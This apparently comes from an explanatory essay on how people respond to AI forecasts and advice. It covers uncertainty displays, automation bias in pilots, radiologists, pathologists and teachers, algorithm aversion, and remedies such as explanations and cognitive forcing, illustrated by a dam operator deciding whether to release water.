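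The 25 per cent is also a rough estimate. With 5 cases in 20, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9 to 49 per cent. Nearly all of that range is above the 10 per cent threshold, so the evidence supports releasing water but isn't quite conclusive. The estimate may also be wrong for nights when operators hold the water, because it comes mostly from nights when they released it.

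The answer also depends on how bad a flood would be.

| Cost of a flood (release = 1) | Expected loss from holding, at 7% | Cheaper choice | Expected loss from holding, at 25% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | Hold | 0.75 | Hold |
| 10 | 0.7 | Hold | 2.5 | Release |
| 20 | 1.4 | Release | 5.0 | Release |

When the chance of flooding is 7 per cent, raising the assumed cost of a flood from 10 to 20 reverses the recommendation, although nothing about the river has changed. A screen that displayed only "hold" or "release" would not show that the recommendation depends on this assumption.

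The developer can instead turn the probability into a question about values. At 25 per cent, releasing is cheaper if a flood is more than 4 times as bad as a release. At 7 per cent, a flood has to be about 14 times as bad. The display for tonight could therefore have three parts:

- **Likelihood:** On 5 of 20 stormy nights, the river peaked more than 0.4 m above the forecast. An error that large would flood the town tonight if you hold the water.
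- **Evidence:** Weak. Tonight's storm is larger than all 20, and operators held the water on only two of those nights.
- **Your judgement:** At this risk, releasing is cheaper on average if you think a flood is more than 4 times as bad as losing the water.

### Does displayed confidence change what people do?

AI researchers often use "confidence" for a model's stated probability that its answer is right, which the IPCC would call a likelihood. People generally respond to it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, including one by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted recommendations more often when the displayed confidence was high. Showing the confidence did not improve people's decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

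Handing low-confidence cases to a person improves the results only if the person does better on them than the model. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of 80 high-confidence cases and 60 per cent of 20 low-confidence ones, or 88 cases out of 100. If a person takes over the 20 low-confidence cases and also gets 60 per cent right, the total is still 88. If the person gets 80 per cent right, it rises to 92. A dam operator can do better than the model if, for example, a live gauge reading has arrived since the model last ran. A similar advantage may explain why confidence displays improved diagnoses in a medical study that *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites.

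In another experiment covered by the review, Rechkemmer and Yin found that people's acceptance of a model's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the confidence the model displayed. In the question-answering study reported in *AI, Take the Wheel*, displayed confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. According to the review, hedged wording such as "it might be" can make people accept fewer answers overall without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

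Displaying high AI certainty can also make people more confident in their own decisions. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants rated this confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. The difference is small, but an overconfident model could make people overconfident too.

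People can learn to correct for a model's overconfidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether an AI had correctly named the more common of two colours in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's displayed confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after each of 50 rounds whether they had judged correctly.

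| AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (more confident when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People at first accepted 62 per cent of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19 per cent by the end. The reversed signal was much harder to learn, and 44 per cent of those who received it never learned to use it well. The experiment also made learning easier than in most jobs, because someone who used the signal perfectly could have been right 97 per cent of the time. At the dam, 20 stormy nights in five winters means four a year, so an operator would need more than 12 winters to see 50. The developer therefore has to correct the stated confidence before the operator sees it.

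### Cadets and the general public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested whether future army officers respond to an adviser's reliability differently from other people. They surveyed 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had been to university, taken from a 2022 survey of nine countries.

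Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing. They called these descriptions high and low confidence, although participants never saw a probability. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

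| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the well-tested adviser, while the public changed theirs almost equally often for both advisers. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to either group. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates of 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for the public, about twice the rates in its main analysis. The comparison between the groups is therefore more reliable than the rates.

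When the AI was wrong in an easier round, cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following it, compared with 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, perhaps because of their training, though they say they cannot prove the cause.

There are other possible explanations. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT was released during the three years between the surveys. The cadets' response to the label shows that they noticed it,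 but not that it helped them, because a well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right in this experiment.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice at about the same rate (44 and 45 per cent), and far more often than they followed wrong advice. This rate is doubtful because it is supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the 516 cadet rounds are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice. Some of the "rejections" may therefore be rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start.

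### When the model gives several answers

For questions with a fixed list of answers, conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a range. On average, the set contains the right answer at the stated rate, and a larger set means the model is less sure. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether these sets help people. They asked 450 people to identify objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of name in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely answers, and some saw a conformal set. The three-answer sets and the conformal sets contained the right answer about equally often.

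People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed sets of three in all three tasks. With the comments, they got 59 per cent right instead of 55. The benefit was greatest when the conformal set had only one answer. The conformal sets varied in size but were also smaller on average, so we can't tell from the main experiment how much of the gain came from the information about uncertainty. People also chose an answer from the conformal set about as often as the set was supposed to contain the right one, which suggests that they understood the stated rate.

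But the model's top answer was right 67 per cent of the time on the comments, so people with its help did worse than the model alone. They also did worse than the model on the names, and beat it only on the photographs, which they saw for about a fifth of a second. The trial gave members of the public quick tasks, showed them the correct answer after each one, and didn't test numerical ranges such as the dam's.

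A person given a set or range still has to decide what to do. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a set does not show which of its members is most likely, so two people can reasonably use it in different ways. They cite a proof that prediction sets are ideal for someone who wants the best possible worst case. At the dam, such a person would release the water, because the general 90 per cent range for holding it reaches 5.1 m, which is above the wall. Someone who minimised the expected loss on the same 99 nights would hold it.

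Hullman and colleagues also warn that people mistake average coverage for a guarantee about an individual case. Even some published papers on medical uses have called prediction sets "personalized". Hullman and colleagues add that researchers shouldn't judge decisions only by whether the outcome matched. A doctor may be right to investigate a possible melanoma even if a harmless condition is more likely. Similarly, if the flood risk is 25 per cent, the river would have stayed below the wall on three out of four nights when an operator releases water. Releasing water was still the better choice if a flood costs 10 times as much as a release.

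### Convincing pictures of the future

Learned world models can show a forecast as video. The dam's screen could play a clip of water rising and stopping just below the top of the wall. The clip would look equally sharp whether the model had been trained on 20 storms like this one or none.

The robot tests by Kim and colleagues showed that realistic video is a poor guide to good decisions. In one test, a model produced a clear video of the arm reaching its target, but the real arm missed. A second model produced a video with a blurred arm and still picked the best available action. A program scored the videos, so these tests don't show how a person watching them would react.

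So far, the claim that people would trust such videos too much rests on argument rather than experimental findings. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "predictive safety illusion" for a confident but wrong prediction that makes a dangerous action look safe, and they say people may over-trust generated pictures of the future. One reason the pictures can be wrong, according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, is that a video generator may lose track of things that are out of sight but affect what happens next. At the dam, the soaked ground under the fields is one of these.

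Even if the model is good, a single video can also mislead by showing only the most likely outcome. If the chance of flood is 25 per cent, the river will most likely stay below the wall, so the video would show a dry town. The developer could instead show 20 small clips side by side, with the town flooding in five of them. Nobody has yet shown that operators would decide better with the 20 clips than with the phrase "5 of 20 stormy nights", which takes much less work to produce.

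## Why do people follow predictions that are wrong?

Much of the early research on this question concerned aircraft cockpits, where computers had taken over monitoring that pilots used to do. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

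At the dam, the operator would make an error of commission by following the on-screen recommendation to hold the water even though a gauge shows the river already rising. If the software failed to warn of a release from the upstream dam and the operator never looked at the gauge, that would be an error of omission.

### Students in a flight simulator

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared the errors people made in a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map.

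Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers simulated the aid and planned its failures. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

| Events | Measure | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 that the aid did not announce | Missed | 2.44 | 0.18 |
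| 6 with a wrong instruction | Instruction followed | 3.92 | No instruction |
| 88 with a right instruction | Correct responses | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| All 100 | Correct responses | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the gap between the groups "should set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

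But students with the aid did better overall. They averaged 88.67, and someone who always followed the aid would have scored 88, so their supervision added almost nothing. They caught nearly six of the aid's twelve failures but got five of the other 88 events wrong.

On average, participants guessed that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it.

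In a second experiment, with 144 students, adding another crew member reduced neither kind of error. Teaching students about both errors beforehand lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. A warning may lead people to question an instruction they are given, but they still won't know from it when to look for something nobody has announced.

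### Explanations for automation bias

Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about why these errors happen. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address every cause. The main explanations describe different behaviour, so different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | What the operator does | Evidence that would support it |
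|---|---|---|
| **Reduced attention** | Never looks at the gauge | The error disappears when the gauge reading is next to the forecast |
| **Anchoring** | Looks at the gauge, but starts from 4.6 m and adjusts too little | The final estimate depends on which number came first |
| **Reasonable trust** | Skips the check because it is rarely worth the time | Checks become more common when errors are likelier or more costly |
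| **Time pressure** | Would check, but has no time | Errors fall when the operator has longer |
| **Fear of blame** | Believes the gauge, but follows the screen | The operator's private estimate differs from the official decision |

Skitka tested whether people fail to look at other evidence or look at it and dismiss it. She asked 70 students to imagine a plane in trouble. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally chose whichever source was more reliable.

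Skitka concluded that students in the simulator followed wrong instructions because they hadn't checked the gauges. This supports reduced attention as an explanation, though the imaginary pilots had no joystick to manage and didn't have to look for the gauge readings.

In her other scenarios, people preferred to act. When a computer recommended shutting down a nuclear reactor and the gauges looked normal, the average was 0.36 in favour of the computer. When the gauges indicated a problem and the computer did not, it was 0.38 in favour of the gauges. Since the simulator's aid usually recommended an action, some errors of commission may have come from this preference rather than from the adviser being a machine. If so, the dam's operators might obey a mistaken "release" more readily than a mistaken "hold".

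Eye-tracking provides further evidence of reduced attention. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists typically found 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent when AI had wrongly marked the image as clear. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time in those cases.

Even someone who notices an error may not correct it if that takes extra work. MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, describes an experiment in which people checked figures that AI had taken from company emissions reports. They made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value as well as flag the wrong one.

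People can anchor, or give too much weight to the first figure they see, even when no machine is involved. The Transmitter recounts a study in which experienced estate agents relied on a house's listing price as heavily as students did when judging its value. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it. Asking operators whether a forecast influenced them may therefore reveal little.

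Skipping a check can also be sensible. Suppose that checking the forecast by hand takes time worth 0.2 units to the dam operator, and that catching a coming flood saves 9 units (the 10 lost in a flood, less the 1 for releasing water). If a check on a calm night would catch a flood once in 100 times, it saves 0.09 units on average and isn't worth making. If a check before a storm would catch one in ten times, it saves 0.9 units on average and is well worth making. Operators who have learned on calm nights that checks find nothing are right to skip them on those nights, but would be wrong to skip them before a storm.

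Operators may follow a wrong prediction because they fear blame, even if they have read every gauge correctly. An operator who wrongly overrides the model has to explain why, while one who follows it can cite its prediction. There is little evidence for this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some airline pilots formally accountable for their performance in a simulator, and this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The experiment didn't test what happens when an organisation punishes people for overriding a model but not for following it.

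The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing indications that had not been there. An investigator who relied on their accounts could wrongly conclude that they had checked the instruments.

### Radiologists with simulated advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. Physician's Weekly reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from AI. The first ten of these ratings were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. RSNA (2023), the radiology society that published the study, describes the ratings as "purportedly suggested by AI", meaning the researchers simulated them.

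AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but they still misread over half the images. Inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings.

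These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no advice. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, some of the drop came from the images. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones.

### Doctors trained to evaluate AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In 2025, the doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources.

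Half the doctors received the model's six recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

Doctors who received the unchanged recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 to 20. This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss there was about 28 points. The doctors who were given errors also got their first choice of diagnosis right less often, in 76 per cent of cases compared with 91 per cent.

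Training didn't fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. But every doctor in the trial had been trained, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It also had no group of doctors working without AI.

### Pathologists with a working AI

Advice that researchers make wrong on purpose may differ from a real system's mistakes, so *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) used a working AI. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they judged the same images again with the AI's estimates. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

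The researchers counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 consultations, or about 7 per cent, an expert changed a right answer to a wrong one that agreed with the AI. In 29, or 5 per cent, an expert changed a wrong answer to a right one with the AI's help.

An expert could make the first kind of change only if the expert had been right and the AI was wrong. The 7 per cent is a share of all consultations, including those where the AI was right, so the rate was higher among cases where the AI could mislead someone.

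The AI did make the estimates more accurate on average. Without time pressure, the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Average accuracy can improve even while more answers move to the wrong side of the 25 per cent threshold, because a small error near the threshold can change the classification and a large error far from it may not.

Experts didn't have to trust the AI blindly for this to happen. Rosbach and colleagues describe the final estimate F as a weighted average of the expert's initial estimate I and the AI's advice A:

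F = (1 − w)I + wA

They found that experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.44. Suppose an expert first estimates 20 per cent and the AI says 40 per cent. The expert's final estimate is then 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or 28.8 per cent, which is above the threshold even though the expert gave more weight to the first estimate. If 20 per cent was right, this counts as automation bias. But it is reasonable to give an equally good and independent adviser about half the weight, so a weight of 0.44 doesn't by itself prove that people relied on the AI too much.

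The experts distinguished somewhat between good and bad advice. When the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, they gave it a weight of 0.74. When it was further away, they still moved towards it, but with a weight of 0.30.

For half the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. They changed from right to wrong in 19 out of 280 cases both with and without it. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The researchers conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but 19 cases in each group is too few to rule out chance. There is better evidence that the countdown increased reliance in general, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Some earlier experiments also found more reliance under time pressure, but others found less.

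More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up across four experience bands, from under five years to over 15, though only two people were in the lowest band. Experts who were more confident in their answers while using the AI relied on it more, but following the AI may have made them more confident.

The experiment also had no comparison group that judged the images twice without AI. Experts often give different answers when they judge the same image twice, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway.

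### Is automation to blame, or any wrong advice?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that results like these may show the effect of wrong information in general, not of automation. A doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis from ChatGPT might also trust it in a colleague's notes.

Researchers could test whether people are more likely to follow wrong advice from a machine by giving them the same wrong advice and changing only its stated source. Suppose doctors get 80 per cent of cases right without advice, 65 per cent with wrong advice from a colleague, and 60 per cent with the same advice from AI. Wrong advice from a colleague would then lower accuracy by 15 percentage points, and attributing it to AI would lower accuracy by another 5. If doctors scored 65 per cent with either adviser, the experiment would provide no evidence of a bias specific to machines.

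Researchers can also compare how people use AI with how they use another tool. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave 372 Danish family doctors a diagnostic signal for urinary infections, telling some that it was an AI prediction and others that it was a dipstick test result. Both were equally accurate, so any difference in how doctors used them would come from the label.

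The West Point study supports the objection, since it made little difference there whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

A larger experiment found a difference, but only for one kind of error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked education experts to review student work alongside a suggested score that was always wrong. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part. The researchers made up the scores and randomly attributed them to AI or to a person. According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, the score was always 5 out of 10, while the work deserved either 8 or 2.

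The researchers measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the right one. PsyPost reports that when the score was too low, the average gap was 22 per cent larger among teachers who thought the score came from AI than among those who thought a colleague had set it. When the score was too high, the supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

Because the advice was identical, wrong information alone can't explain the difference for low scores. Megalokonomou, quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot*, says people read strictness from AI as competence but don't give leniency the same benefit of the doubt. The experiment shows the pattern more clearly than the reason for it. It also tested only one simple grading task, and a doctor or dam operator may have different expectations of machines.

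The objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the danger. If people follow any confident adviser, telling them that AI makes mistakes addresses only part of the problem. A hospital still has to deal with wrong advice from its software, whatever the reason doctors follow it. Software can also repeat the same mistake for every doctor who uses it, while a colleague's mistake usually reaches fewer people.

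### Rejecting predictions that are right

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use a model even when it performs better than the alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who named it in a 2015 paper, found that people who had watched a model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. People tended to lose confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

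Professionals can also give AI too little weight without disliking it. In an experiment, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* found that AI predictions didn't always improve radiologists' performance, because the radiologists underweighted them. The radiologists also treated the predictions and their own information as independent when the two were not.

This second mistake can make agreement with a model look more convincing than it is. Suppose the dam operator initially thinks a flood is as likely as not. Taken alone, the model's forecast would raise the odds of a flood to 3 to 1, and so would the operator's own judgement. If the two were independent, together they would raise the odds to 9 to 1, a 90 per cent chance of flood. But if both are based entirely on the same rain forecast, the second adds nothing, and the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

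Doctors may also fail to benefit from access to a good model. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial shows that access to a more accurate model may barely improve people's decisions. But it was only one trial and used written cases, so it doesn't show that the model would outperform doctors in a hospital.

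### Why "people trust machines too much" is too simple

Sánchez found that the evidence that AI helps doctors detect disease is stronger than the evidence that relying on it harms them. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with weaker designs. Experiments that deliberately give wrong advice in a quarter or half of cases can show how people respond to errors, but not how often those errors would happen in practice.

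Reducing trust in all predictions can make decisions worse. If the dam model is right on 80 of the 100 nights when it and the operator disagree about whether a flood is coming, an operator who always overrides it will be wrong on those 80 nights.

| How the operator responds | Wrong forecasts followed | Right forecasts rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the model | 20 | 0 | 20 |
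| Follows it on half the nights, chosen at random | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Spots half its errors, but also rejects five right forecasts | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The last two operators over-rely on the model equally often, but one makes more than three times as many mistakes. They differ in how well they can tell when the model is wrong, which a study that counted only over-reliance would miss.

Different conditions seem to favour each error, though the evidence for some of them is limited.

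| Condition | Error it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checking or correcting takes effort | Over-reliance | The emissions experiment and, less directly, Skitka's scenarios |
| The person has little experience | Over-reliance | Both the mammography and pathology experiments, although the estate agents' experience didn't protect them |
| Time is short | Probably over-reliance | More reliance in the pathology experiment, but mixed results elsewhere |
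| The error looks like strictness | Over-reliance | One large experiment with teachers |
| The person has watched the model fail | Under-reliance | Research on algorithm aversion |
| The person was already confident in another answer | Probably under-reliance | A small effect in the pathology experiment, which didn't separate right advice from wrong |

The same operator could make both errors in one winter. After weeks of calm nights when the forecast was nearly always close, the operator might stop checking the gauges and miss the first sign of a flood. After that failure, the operator might ignore the model on calm nights too, when it is usually right.

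## What reduces over-reliance, and what has failed to?

A good remedy for over-reliance makes people reject more wrong predictions without making them reject more right ones. Overall accuracy alone can't show this, because it also rises when people follow a good model more often. Organisations can choose from five main remedies.

| Remedy | How it is meant to work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanations** | The person reads the model's reasons and notices when they are wrong | Reading time, and sometimes more trust in wrong advice |
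| **Cognitive forcing** | The person has to think about the case before accepting advice | Time, effort and annoyance |
| **Nudges** | A signal shows which advice needs checking | Building a signal that is accurate for each case |
| **Training** | The person learns when and how the model fails | Staff time, and new training when the model changes |
| **Deferral** | Each case goes either to the model or to a person | Records of how well each does alone |

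### Explanations

The dam's forecast might come with a one-line explanation that the river will peak at 4.6 m because the ground is no wetter than usual and the rain will be moderate. An operator who knew the ground was soaked could reject the forecast. But in most experiments, people given explanations follow the advice more often, whether it is right or wrong.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were fairly priced, with help from an AI whose advice was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw written explanations, and some also saw the two assessments behind the advice, one based on the car's photographs and one on its specifications.

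| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Without separate assessments | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| With separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |

The explanations led people to follow more of the right advice but didn't help them catch the wrong advice. The small fall from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent could be due to chance. These figures imply that people judged 62 per cent of the cars correctly without explanations and 65 per cent with them. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75 per cent.

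Showing the separate assessments made people significantly worse at rejecting wrong advice. It still raised accuracy slightly, because most of the advice was right. The separate assessments would lower accuracy if the AI were right less than about 55 per cent of the time, assuming people responded to a weaker AI in the same way.

The harm came from cases where the two assessments agreed, in which the share of wrong advice that people rejected fell from 37.5 to 25 per cent. Agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same AI model, so they could share its mistakes. Seeing the assessments disagree made no difference to what people did. Nobody had told them what a disagreement meant, and they got no feedback to learn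 from.

Explanations fail partly because people may not examine them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Another reason is that an explanation of how an AI reached its answer may contain no new evidence about the case. Mishra and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which AI help improved people's performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further.

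Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer much easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without doing either. For example, someone who doubts an AI's calorie estimate for a meal gains little from estimates for each ingredient, which are just as hard to check.

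They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time, and half the participants also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where checking whether the path crossed a wall was far easier than solving the maze. In further experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow or when they earned more for being right.

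The mazes suited explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible error. If a river model is wrong about the soil, its explanation may still be consistent. An explanation is therefore most useful if it points to something the operator can check independently. The dam's screen could show the model's predicted river level between the two dams next to the current gauge reading. If this reduced the effort of a check from 0.2 units to 0.05, checking would be worthwhile even on a calm night, when it saves 0.09 units on average.

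### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to consider another diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 people recruited online. Each participant looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggestions. The researchers tried three kinds of forcing: making participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The results below are for picking the ingredient.

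| | AI with explanations | AI with explanations and forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy didn't improve. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain. For the full decision, including the replacement, forcing reduced over-reliance only from 30 to 26 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

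People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Across all the designs, those who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a deployer who relied on a satisfaction survey might pick the design that most encouraged over-reliance. On the full decision, forcing clearly helped only people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, though both groups got better at picking the ingredient.

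### The heart-sound trial

The meal experiment used an AI with a constant error rate. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse, and whether forcing would help them. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 early-career doctors and 11 more experienced doctors.

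Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, in four blocks of ten, and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers wrote the AI's recommendations themselves, so that 90 per cent were right in the first block, 60 per cent in the second, 50 per cent in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

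Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

| | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% | 0% |
| Participants right, both groups | 81% | 58% |
| Average confidence in own answers, out of 5 | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Average trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.03 |

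Participants caught many of the AI's errors in the last block, where anyone who always followed it would have scored zero. But forcing them to answer before they saw the AI's answer didn't help. In that block, those who had to answer first were right 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance with two possible answers, while those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 per cent of the time.

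Whether forcing did harm is less certain. Each group had 24 people, and a rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 13-point gap between about 2 points in favour of forcing and 27 points against it.

People who had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation did not give significantly worse first answers as the trial went on. Their final accuracy therefore seems to have fallen because they changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the recommendation. Having to answer first made them think about each case, but it didn't give them enough reason to prefer their own answer.

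After the experiment, only six participants (12.5 per cent) mentioned the AI's decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5 per cent said it had become less reliable.

One possible cause is that everyone was told at the start that the AI had achieved 96 per cent accuracy in validation. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that this figure led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Participants' confidence in their first, unaided answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. This explanation is tentative because no group did the task without hearing the figure. If it is right, advertising a model's average accuracy may make a later failure harder to notice. The dam's "90 per cent" could likewise lead an operator to dismiss their own doubts about the forecast before an unusually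 large storm.

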